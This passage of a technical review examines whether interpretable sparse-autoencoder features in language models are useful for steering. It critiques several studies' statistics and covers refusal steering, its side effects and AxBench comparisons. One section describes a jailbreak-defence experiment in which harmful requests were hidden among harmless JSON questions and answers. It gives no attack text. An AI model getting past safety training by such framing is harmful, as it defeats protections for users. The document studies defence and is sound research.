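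Wang and colleagues argue that training SAEs for reconstruction makes their features interpretable without making them useful for steering. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that the SAEs that reconstructed best were the least interpretable.

None of the groups isolates a single design choice. Each sparsity group mixes three language models, and average steering scores were higher on Qwen than on either Gemma model. A cleaner test would compare the five designs within one model at one sparsity. The study contains 18 such sets of five SAEs, which give 180 pairs, but the published groupings mix these pairs with less closely matched ones.

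### Noise and shared descriptions

Noise in the steering scores pulls tau towards zero, so the underlying relationship may well be stronger than 0.298. Each SAE's steering score is an average over 500 answers, the great majority of which score 0. If successful answers score about 1.2 on average, the standard error of an SAE's steering score is roughly 0.02 to 0.04, depending on how similar the five answers for one feature are. The averages of the five designs on Gemma 2 2B range only from 0.117 to 0.142, so noise this large makes many pairs of SAEs swap places at random.

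Using the same description in both tests has a less predictable effect. As with the CLIP-Dissect labels, wrong descriptions make the two scores look more closely related, but vague ones can make them look less related. Wang and colleagues give the example of a feature described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", which scored 0.57 on interpretability and 1.32 on steering. Nearly any answer contains words for actions, so a judge could find this concept in text that steering had hardly changed, and AxBench does not subtract the score that the unsteered model would get.

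At the other extreme, a feature for the symbol pi in mathematical expressions scored a perfect 1.00 on interpretability and 0 on steering. Few everyday instructions can be answered relevantly with a mention of pi, so the choice of concept may partly explain this failure. Many of the study's concepts, such as gravitational lensing or the phrase "as a function of", are similarly hard to include in a relevant answer, probably because the SAEs' training text includes many research papers.

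The most interpretable features within each SAE did not steer especially well. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 10% of features with the highest interpretability scores, average steering fell by 35% on Gemma 2 2B and by 19% on Gemma 2 9B, but rose by 10% on Qwen. It fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and design. On both Gemma models, the most interpretable features tended to steer worse, even though more interpretable SAEs tended to steer better. The 10% is only 10 features per SAE, and highly specific concepts like pi may be over-represented among them. Still, someone who uses interpretability to choose an SAE can't expect the same method to work for choosing features inside it.

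### Selecting features by token confidence

Wang and colleagues suspected that the many features with no effect on the output were hiding a closer relationship, and looked for a cheap way to remove them. Their selector measures how much a feature changes the model's certainty about the next token. Let $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$ be the $k$ highest next-token probabilities. Token confidence is

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_{(j)}$$

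Despite the name, a lower value means that the model is more confident. The selector is the difference that the feature makes:

$$\Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{steered}}) - C_k(p_{\text{unsteered}})$$

The prompt is "From my experience," and the steering factor is 10. In the main experiments $k$ is 1, so only the probability of the top token matters. If steering raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.8, $\Delta C_1$ is $-\log 0.8 + \log 0.2$, or about −1.4. If steering lowers it from 0.2 to 0.05, $\Delta C_1$ is about +1.4. Features with $\Delta C_1$ near zero barely affect the model's certainty, and the selector discards them. Selection does not depend on which tokens become more likely, so a feature can be selected for a strong effect unrelated to its description. The output score of Arad and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues use for comparison, checks whether the feature promotes the tokens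 that the logit lens predicts.

| Model | All features | Selected by output score | Selected by token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

These are average steering scores on a scale from 0 to 2. Token confidence raised the score to roughly double or more, while the instruction-following rating stayed close to its original level. Token confidence beat the output score in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design. The largest exception was Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, where token confidence reached 0.143 and the output score reached 0.389.

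Part of the gain comes from the selection procedure. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several sets of features with extreme values of $\Delta C_k$ in each direction, some containing a single feature, measured how well each set steered, and kept the best. Choosing the best of several small sets raises the score even if $\Delta C_k$ carries no information about steering. For example, if 15% of features have a steering score of 1 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.15, but the better of two features picked at random has an expected score of $1 - 0.85^2$, or about 0.28. Repeating the procedure with random sets of the same sizes would show how much of the improvement comes from token confidence.

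The steering score also depends on the choice of $k$. On Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.328 with $k = 1$ but 0.245 with $k = 10$, hardly better than the 0.233 from the output score. On Qwen it ranged from 0.302 to 0.399. Wang and colleagues adopted $k = 1$ because it gave the best results on these two models, which again favours their method.

They report that token confidence improves steering by 52.52% over selection by output score, but the averages in the table imply smaller improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. Relative to using all features, selection by token confidence raised the steering score by an average of 127.63% across the three models, and selection by output score raised it by 75.11%. The reported 52.52% is the difference between these two figures, so it is in percentage points of the original score. The improvement over selection by output score is about 30% (2.2763 / 1.7511 ≈ 1.30).

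### Does the relationship vanish after selection?

Wang and colleagues claim that the link between interpretability and steering disappears, and can even turn negative, when only the best features for steering are kept. Their preprint supports this with a tau of −0.069 and an interval from −0.202 to 0.067. The interval includes zero, so even at face value the result is not evidence of a negative relationship.

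There is a bigger problem with the quantity they correlated with interpretability, which was each SAE's percentage gain from selection:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{g_{\text{selected}} - g_{\text{all}}}{g_{\text{all}}}$$

Here $g_{\text{all}}$ is the steering score with all the features and $g_{\text{selected}}$ is the score after selection. An SAE that steers well before selection has a larger denominator, so its percentage gain tends to be smaller. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.36 and another's from 0.10 to 0.30. The first SAE steers better both before and after selection, but it gains 80% while the second gains 200%. More interpretable SAEs had higher scores before selection, so we should expect them to have smaller percentage gains even if they still steer better afterwards.

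Wang and colleagues correct this in the conference version by comparing interpretability with the selected steering score itself. Tau then becomes slightly positive, at 0.082 (with an interval from −0.056 to 0.224), which means that the more interpretable SAE of a pair steers better about 54% of the time. Tau differs clearly from zero in only one of the 14 groups, TopK SAEs, where it is positive (0.47, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.80). Wang and colleagues still write in the conference abstract that the correlation can become negative. Some groups do have a negative tau, but chance could explain all of these values.

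The drop from 0.298 to 0.082 may be partly real, but noise would also produce a drop. If the features vary equally, an average over 5 selected features has a standard error about 4.5 times as large as an average over 100. Noisier scores give a smaller tau.

The corrected comparison also doesn't test whether interpretability matters among the features that steer best. Its interpretability score is still the average over all 100 sampled features of an SAE, most of which the selection discards. The selected features could be much clearer or much less clear than that average. Testing the claim would require comparing the selected features' steering scores with their own interpretability scores. Wang and colleagues already have both scores for every feature in the sample, so this would take no new experiments.

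## Experiments that change one feature and trace the result

Average scores show that many interpretable features steer badly, but they don't explain why. To find out, researchers change one feature and trace the effects through the rest of the model. These experiments cover fewer features than the surveys, and often only one behaviour, but they can show where a feature's effect stops matching its label.

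### One feature removed in many contexts

Hoang and colleagues ask whether a feature has the same effect wherever it is active. They take a context $c$ in which feature $j$ is on, pass the activation through the SAE, and let the model continue from the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}_c$. Then they set feature $j$ to zero and let the model continue from that version. The effect of the removal is the difference between the two sets of logits:

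$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = y_c\big(\hat{x}_c - f_j(x_c)\,d_j\big) - y_c(\hat{x}_c)$$

Both runs start from the SAE's reconstructed vector, so reconstruction error can't cause the difference between them. The decoder fixes the direction of the change at this layer, so if the effects point in different directions, the later layers must cause that difference.

Up to 64 contexts per feature give a cloud of effects, each with one number for every token in the vocabulary. Hoang and colleagues scale each effect to length 1 and take the average cosine over all pairs:

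$$C_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} \cos\big(\Delta_j^{(a)}, \Delta_j^{(b)}\big)$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature has almost the same effect everywhere. When the value is low, further tests check whether the effects lie along one line but in opposite directions, form a few clusters, or stay within a handful of dimensions. Many sets of effects pass none of these tests.

The study compares two kinds of feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Value-like features carry fixed information, such as which country a city is in, and Hoang and colleagues find them with the RAVEL editing test. Pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. A feature counts as pointer-like if it is active on at least 90% of a task's examples, regardless of the words in them. In one task, the model reads a string of random words, is later shown the start of the string again,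 and has to give the word that came next. In another, it completes rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a", where the correct next word is "stopin".

The pointer-like features clearly affect the model's performance. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine of them from a TopK SAE, accuracy on a task that assigns labels to word combinations fell from 100% to 18%. When they removed nine other features with similar activity, accuracy averaged 94%.

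| Features | Number tested | One consistent direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse or unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 1,078 (14.0%) | 6,620 (85.8%) |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 424 (36.3%) | 718 (61.5%) |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 530 (30.3%) | 1,211 (69.2%) |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 (1.3%) | 3 (1.3%) | 233 (97.5%) |

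Almost no value-like or pointer-like feature has one consistent direction. The effects of value-like features stay within a few dimensions fairly often, but this is rare for pointer-like features, whose target word changes with the prompt.

The cosine covers the whole vocabulary, while someone who steers usually cares about a few tokens, so these figures don't mean that steering with a single feature works only 1% of the time. Suppose a feature always promotes "France" and related words by the same amount, and this shared part of its effect has length 1. Suppose it also causes changes of length 2 that differ in every context and are at right angles to the shared part and to each other. The cosine between any two effects is then $1/(1+4) = 0.2$, so the feature would fail the test even though it reliably promotes "France".

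Removing a feature also differs from turning it up, because removal takes away the amount that the feature normally contributes, while steering often adds several times that amount in texts where the feature is off. The value-like group is loose, since RAVEL selected up to a fifth of an SAE's features, which can hardly all represent countries. The comparison has no interpretability score for each feature, so it can't show whether readable features are more or less consistent than others.

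### Unknown names and refusals

A feature can also be an excellent detector but have no effect on the behaviour that seems to go with it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matching questions about real things. The model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier on the residual stream separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 1.000, meaning it scored every invented case higher than every real one.

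An SAE feature in layer 22 was nearly as good. It was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones, so "unknown name" would be an accurate description. Galeone and colleagues amplified it by up to 50 times, but the refusal rate (how often the model said it didn't know) did not change. The only effect was the loss of two correct answers about real things.

To explain such failures, they measured the angle between a direction that detects invented names and a direction that produces refusals. They built both from the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final vector into token scores. Each token's row in that matrix is the direction that most directly raises that token's score. The detection direction is the average row for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and "There", minus the average row for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". The refusal direction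 is the average row for tokens such as "No" and "cannot", minus the average row for tokens such as "Yes" and "is".

The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Galeone and colleagues also built a detection direction from the activations alone, by subtracting the average for real things from the average for invented ones. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about ±0.02.

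They found similar values, from 0.12 to 0.20, in four models from three families, and they treat this small positive cosine as a stable property of language models. But the choice of tokens could produce it. "I" is among the promoted tokens for both directions, and "The" is among the subtracted tokens for both, while "It" is promoted in one and subtracted in the other. If the rows for different tokens were unrelated and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of

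$$\frac{\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{4}}{\sqrt{10/25}\,\sqrt{8/16}} \approx 0.11$$

The 83 degrees may therefore reflect the word lists more than anything about how the model uses its knowledge.

Galeone and colleagues steered a model along two directions that separate invented from real names almost perfectly. Both are nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, yet they still changed the model's behavior, in opposite ways. Pushing along the hand-picked detection direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%. When they pushed along the direction from average activations, the model refused less often and made up more answers.

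### A format that one direction controls

Galeone and colleagues contrast this with output formatting. When they asked the same model for data in JSON, a structured text format, it always wrapped the answer in code-block markers. They took the unembedding row for an opening brace and subtracted the row for the code marker. Adding the resulting direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every answer to 32 simple arithmetic questions, and the answers stayed correct. The added vector was only 0.6% of the activation's length. None of 100 random directions affected the markers.

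The same direction also separates the activations that lead to wrapped answers from those that lead to clean ones. Because one vector is used for both detection and control of formatting, the angle between them is 0 degrees by construction. When Galeone and colleagues built a separate detection direction for formatting from average activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the controlling one, as was the case for refusals. They conclude that the angle does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

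This is partly because no single detection direction exists. The two built for invented names have a cosine similarity of only 0.11. Many different directions can pick out the same signal, depending on which other signals they cancel, as with filters in brain imaging.

A topic can also have more than one control direction. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, steered four models towards ten simple topics with several methods. Steering with SAE features changed the activations in a direction nearly perpendicular to the change from steering with the logit lens, even when both methods brought the topic into the text. The cosine between a detector and a controller therefore depends on which pair the researcher built.

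The two behaviours did differ in how well the controlling direction worked as a detector. The formatting direction detected formatting almost perfectly, while the refusal direction had an AUC of about 0.7 for invented names. Two behaviours are too few to establish a rule, but future tests could check whether the difference holds more generally.

Galeone and colleagues also tried a compromise, rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On 30 questions with obviously invented names, refusals rose from 40% to 73%, and on 30 with subtler inventions they rose from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. But this test compared the rotated direction only with no steering, and the rotation itself may have contributed little. In an earlier trial on 20 invented names, every mixture from pure detection to pure refusal gave a refusal rate between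 80% and 90%, compared with 60% without steering.

### A feature for unknown names that does work

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had earlier got the opposite result from a feature with much the same meaning in the same model. They asked Gemma 2 2B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got everything wrong. For each of the four types, they calculated how much more often each SAE feature was active on unknown names than on known ones. They then chose the feature whose smallest difference across the four types was the largest. It is active on "Wilson Brown" but not on "LeBron James", and on the film title "20 Angry Men" but not on "12 Angry Men".

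Turning this feature up made the chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. In one example, it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Ferrando and colleagues then altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the feature's direction, and refusals fell sharply. The SAE came from the base model, which had not been trained to refuse, so chat training apparently used a signal the base model already had. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

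The choice of layer may explain why one of these features works and the other doesn't. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers, with scores levelling off around layer 9 of 26. In later layers, some attention heads (components that copy information from one token to another) retrieve facts about a name. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-name feature reduces the attention these heads pay to the name. Steering in layer 22 probably comes too late to have this effect. Galeone and colleagues found that the model could do without attention from layer 17 onwards, which suggests that the heads have finished retrieving facts by then.

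The studies also differ in where and how strongly they steer. Ferrando and colleagues steered at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn, using a steering vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Neither experiment varies layer, position and strength separately for one feature, so we can't say which of them determined the outcome. An automatic description of either feature would probably mention unfamiliar names, so someone who chose between them by description alone could easily pick the one that has no effect.

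### Steering that works for an unexpected reason

Successful steering doesn't prove that a feature represents the concept it seems to control. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) gives an example from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training.

Their measure, nonlocality, describes how widely a feature's activation depends on the preceding text. For each token $t$ up to the one where the feature is active, they calculate how strongly the activation $f$ responds to a small change in that token's starting vector $e_t$. They turn these sensitivities into shares that add up to 1, and take the entropy:

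$$p_t = \frac{\|\partial f / \partial e_t\|^2}{\sum_{s} \|\partial f / \partial e_s\|^2} \qquad\qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

$H$ is 0 if only one token matters and 3 bits if eight tokens matter equally. Its maximum for a 128-token window is 7 bits. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name "Robert" has an $H$ near 0, while one for expressions of uncertainty averages 5.0 bits.

To check that nonlocality tracks more than sentence length or word frequency, Lin and colleagues took the words that most activate a feature and inserted them into unrelated passages. Some features activated on the words alone, while others stayed inactive without the right context. When one feature of each kind was picked at random, the one that needed context had the higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time. Features with high nonlocality were also somewhat more likely to stay active when the text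 was paraphrased (correlation 0.27).

They then examined 25 features that an earlier method selects as a defence against jailbreaks. The method compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak, and picks the features whose activations differ most. Of the 25 features, 21 had a nonlocality of zero, because they were active almost only on the first token of the plain request. The comparison had picked up a difference in position, since only the plain request starts at the beginning of the prompt.

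These positional features nevertheless gave the best defence. Lin and colleagues tested 404 harmful requests hidden among harmless questions and answers in JSON. The unsteered model resisted 51% of these attacks. Steering with the 21 positional features raised this to 91%, while steering with the four features that responded to content left it at 50%. A random direction of the same length as the positional steering vector reached 63%, so part of the improvement doesn't depend on the specific direction. Someone who saw only the successful defence might have named the 21 features "harmful request", even though they respond to position.

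In this example, nonlocality adds little to what we can learn from where the features are active. The first token has nothing before it, so any feature active only there automatically scores zero. The measure is more informative for features that occur throughout a text.

High nonlocality does not reliably make a feature better for steering. On a set of competition maths problems, turning up the 20% of features with the highest nonlocality raised a reasoning model's accuracy from 86.5% to 91.1%. But turning up the lowest 20% raised it to 90.3%, and turning up a random 20% raised it to 90.1%. In other models, turning up either the highest or the lowest group reduced accuracy.

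### Crowded features and the size of the push

Khan and colleagues measure how strongly a feature must be pushed to steer the model, whereas the experiments above test whether it steers at all. For each feature, they find the lowest of eight steering strengths, from 0.25 to 20, that raises refusals by 10 percentage points. They compare this strength with how crowded the feature's neighbourhood is in the SAE's decoder. Their main measure of crowding, neighbour density, is the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and the 50 most similar decoder directions. It can be calculated from the SAE's weights alone.

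A negative rank correlation in the table means that crowded features need a smaller push.

| Model and layer | Features that reached the threshold | All features tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | −0.288 | −0.206 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, larger SAE | −0.435 | −0.394 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | −0.512 | −0.222 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 24 | −0.125 | −0.149 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | −0.546 | −0.523 |
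| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | −0.327 | −0.258 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | −0.220 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | about 0.01 | 0.275 |

The relationship is strongest in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Elsewhere it is often modest, and in layer 22 of the smaller Gemma model it falls by more than half when the features that never reached the threshold are included. They should be included because they are the hardest to steer. In layer 24, strong steering made the text incoherent and the relationship disappeared. In Qwen3, the features that never reached the threshold were more crowded, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma.

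Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing an activation along a crowded feature, one with many close neighbours, also moves it along the neighbours' directions. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a typical feature has a cosine of 0.40 with its nearest neighbour and an average of 0.21 with its nearest 50. A push of length 10 along the feature therefore also moves the activation by 4 along the nearest neighbour's direction, and by an average of about 2 along the directions of the nearest 50. If many of these neighbours also promote refusal, their small contributions add up, and a weaker push is enough to make the model refuse.

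Khan and colleagues averaged the decoder directions of all their safety-related features and treated the result as a general refusal direction. The neighbours of easily steered features had an average cosine similarity of 0.129 with that direction, compared with 0.038 for the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

This doesn't show that the neighbours cause the steering effect. The language model receives only the added vector, so deleting all 50 neighbours from the SAE would change neither the vector nor its effect. Crowding can only be a sign of something in the model itself, such as later layers that respond to many related directions in that region. A simpler possibility is that features pointing towards refusal steer well because they point that way, and also tend to have neighbours that do the same. Comparing features that are equally aligned with the refusal direction but differ in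 crowding would separate the two explanations.

If recruitment is real, steering a crowded feature could take a smaller push but be less specific. A refusal feature might have neighbours for weapons, illness or legal advice, and a push would add a little of each to the model's activations. But a smaller push should disturb the model less overall. It is unclear which effect is larger, because Khan and colleagues did not measure off-target effects. Their refusal detector also looked only for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and missed more than 40% of the refusals in a check, so the true minimum pushes are probably smaller than reported.

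Duan did measure side effects, for 300 features in each of four models. Duan adds a feature's decoder direction at the last token of a text and records two things. One is stability, the average cosine between the change in the logits in each context and the average change over all contexts. The other is how far the disturbance spreads among the features of a later SAE, relative to the size of the effect on the output:

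$$\text{spread} = \frac{\text{average number of later features that change by more than } 0.05}{\text{average length of the change in the logits}}$$

Dividing by the size of the effect prevents a feature that does nothing from looking perfectly clean. Duan then tries to predict both measures from properties of the feature known before steering. Crowding in the decoder was the leading predictor in GPT-2 Small but not in the other models, so it can't be a general explanation for side effects. In Pythia-70M, the spread depended most on which tokens the feature promotes directly, and in Gemma 2 2B, on the geometry of the encoder. In Llama 3.1 8B, both geometry and direct effects on tokens were predictive.

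Duan's push has a length of 1 in every model, which is very small for some of them. Ferrando and colleagues' figures imply that residual stream vectors in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B are around 200 to 275 long, so the push changes them by about half a percent. The features that spread least under such a small push may not be the ones that spread least at strengths that visibly change the text.

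### What else changes when a feature goes up

By late 2024, researchers had found that steering had side effects at useful strengths. Anthropic steered 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet by factors from −20 to 20 and tested the model with multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, medicine, social bias and politics. Scores on the general knowledge questions stayed close to normal for all 29 features between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply outside that range.

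Even within the safe range, a feature's name was an unreliable guide to what would change. Raising a feature for discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Over the same range, a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as its name suggests. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

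Some side effects were beneficial. Steering with a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered most kinds of bias, including age bias by 17%, and did not reduce accuracy on the bias questions. In a small comparison, prompt instructions had off-target effects similar to those of steering. Some of these effects may therefore come from how the model links political topics rather than from a fault in the features.

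O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much performance a model loses when it is steered towards refusing harmful requests. They asked Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail, and recorded which SAE features were active while it refused. They clamped each of these features in turn on 250 other prompts and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently. They then clamped this feature at 10 or 12 for every prompt, and repeated the experiment with a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, MMLU is a test of general knowledge and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

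| Model and method | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini, safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini, feature clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini, feature clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
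| Llama 3.1 8B, feature clamped at 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |

The steered Phi-3 Mini scored lower because it gave wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C far too often. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the model had refused to answer questions, which would have lowered its scores, and found no refusals. The SAE's reconstruction error can't be the cause, because they added back the part of the activation that the SAE missed.

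To see whether the problem was specific to refusal, they steered with a feature for Western philosophy. Accuracy fell again, in some cases by more than with the refusal feature. In one answer, the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage seems to come from holding one feature at a high value on every token, whatever the feature represents. Every feature tested had a clear meaning, so we can't tell from this experiment whether such features do more or less damage than others.

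Bhalla and colleagues steered text towards topics such as chess, coffee and yoga on 210 open-ended prompts, and counted an attempt as successful if the topic word appeared within 30 tokens. They also had a language model grade the coherence of each text, and its grades agreed well with those of human raters. To compare methods fairly, they measured the strength of each intervention by how far it moved the activation relative to the activation's length.

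SAE features needed much larger changes than the logit lens to reach a reasonable success rate. With the logit lens and a trained variant of it, about 50% to 60% of attempts succeeded while the text stayed close to its normal coherence. SAE features gave a worse balance between success and coherence, and asking the model to write about the topic worked better than every method that changed the activations. Bhalla and colleagues blame the SAEs' results mainly on poor labels. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes turned out to be about beans. Their steering method added to the problem because it passed on only the rebuilt vector, so the SAE's reconstruction error distorted the text even before they changed any feature.

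The comparison also favours the logit lens because success meant producing one particular word, and the logit lens promotes particular words directly. The logit lens had no suitable set of tokens to promote for French, while the SAEs had a feature for the language.

The side effects of steering depend partly on the layer where the vector is added. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* compares the gain in the target word's probability with the disturbance to 50 unrelated prompts, using vectors made from average activations instead of SAE features. For continuing sequences such as the days of the week in Gemma 2 2B, the ratio of gain to disturbance was 1.31 in layer 24 and zero in layer 13. For arithmetic, it was 0.84 in the best layer and 0.094 in the middle one. The better layers were those where the logit lens could already decode the right answer from the activations, so for single-word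 answers, steering in a late layer can have a stronger effect and disturb unrelated prompts less.

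## Choosing features to steer with

Most people who want to steer a model download a trained SAE with tens of thousands of features and have to decide which to turn up. They can choose features by their descriptions, by their effect on the output, or by how their activity differs between examples of the desired behaviour and examples of the opposite. These rules pick different features, and a rule can raise the average steering score just by leaving out some of the concepts people asked for.

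### Picking a feature by its published description

AxBench tests the simplest rule. For each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features, so each concept came with the feature whose description it was taken from.

The competing methods started from the concept's name. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. Other methods needed examples, so GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 texts containing the concept and Gemma supplied 72 ordinary answers, at a total cost of about one cent per concept. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on the ordinary answers from the average on the concept texts and steers with the result. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to both detect and produce the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the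 model by training a small set of extra weights on the concept texts.

| Method (Gemma 2 9B) | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.108 | 0.099 |

People understandably read these scores as a failure of SAEs. Subtracting two averages steered better than the SAE, even though training an SAE takes far more compute and the concepts came from the SAE's own list. The subtraction also detected the concepts better, with an average AUC of 0.94 against 0.70 for the SAE.

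But using the SAE's own list helped the SAE less than it seems, because a wrong description hurts only the SAE. The other methods start from the description, and the judge grades them against it, while the SAE has to use the feature that came with it. The gap between the SAE and difference-in-means also nearly closes in layer 31, where difference-in-means beat the SAE feature on 52% of concepts, counting ties as half.

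The linear probe in the last row, which Wu and colleagues trained only to detect the concept, was one of the best detectors in the benchmark (0.94 on average) but steered worse than the SAE features. Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns predicts that detection and steering can differ in this way.

Hand-picking a feature helps, but not enough to match prompting. For *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, David Louapre searched Neuronpedia's features for Llama 3.1 8B and found 19 that clearly referred to the tower. Steering with the only one in layer 15, at a carefully tuned strength, scored 0.44 on AxBench's scale, while prompting scored 1.67. Steering with eight of the features at once, in four layers, was only marginally better than steering with one.

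### Keeping features that change the output

Arad and colleagues argue that the poor result in AxBench came partly from its choice of features. They repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B with the same concept-feature pairs, then discarded features with a low output score. A low score means that steering with the feature did little to promote the tokens on its logit lens list.

| Features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
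|---|---|---|
| All, in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the repeat | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench, based on the first and last rows. Their higher baseline before any filtering, shown in the second row, accounts for 29% of that gain in layer 20 and three quarters in layer 31. The strictest filter raised the score over that baseline by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31.

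The baseline may be higher because Arad and colleagues used a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o-mini) and different instructions, matched to the concept's genre, such as a maths problem for a mathematical concept. They also averaged each rating over the answers before taking the harmonic mean of the three ratings, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages over answers. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it. Suppose steering with a feature makes two of five answers express the concept but ignore the instruction (concept 2, instruction 0), and has no effect on the other three (concept 0, instruction 2), with perfect fluency throughout. AxBench scores every answer 0, because each fails on either concept or instruction. Averaging first gives 0.8 for concept, 1.2 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and their harmonic mean is 1.16.

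This weakens the comparison with other methods, whose scores come straight from AxBench. In layer 31, the filtered features beat ReFT-r1 by 0.470 to 0.401, but the unfiltered ones already scored 0.387. For layer 20, Arad and colleagues say that SAE features reach 90.7% of the score of the best method that works on activations, but that is their ratio to LoRA's score, and their ratio to ReFT-r1's is 87%.

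Arad and colleagues found better evidence for the filter in a larger sample of random features from every layer. They counted how many tokens from each feature's logit lens list appeared in 20 tokens of steered text. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with an output score above 0.9, while discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. However, the filter and the measure of success use the same list of tokens, so they are bound to agree to some extent.

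### The concepts that drop out

Arad and colleagues don't report how many AxBench concepts survived each threshold, but their scores set an upper limit. A steering score can't be negative, so the surviving features can't contribute more than the whole unfiltered average. If $c$ is the share that survived the strictest filter in layer 20, then

$$c \times 0.546 \le 0.293, \quad\text{so}\quad c \le 0.54$$

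At least 46% of the concepts therefore dropped out in layer 20, and by the same reasoning at least 18% in layer 31. The real losses were probably much larger, since a threshold of 0.01 was enough to remove about 60% of features in the sample from all layers. Khan and colleagues applied a similar test with that threshold to 300 safety-related features in layer 20 of the same model, and 75 passed.

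Prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 were tested on all 500 concepts, including those the filter discarded. The concepts it kept are probably easier for every method, since a feature gets a high output score by making one particular token likely, and a concept that fits in a single word is easy to work into an answer. Lin and colleagues make the related point that the usual selection rules don't generally separate features for abstract ideas from features for single tokens. A fair comparison would score the other methods on only the concepts the filter kept.

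A more basic limit is that AxBench supplies one feature per concept, so the filter can't replace a poor feature with a better one for the same concept, and steering doesn't improve for any concept. Users learn which features not to rely on, which is useful, but they still need another method to steer with a discarded concept.

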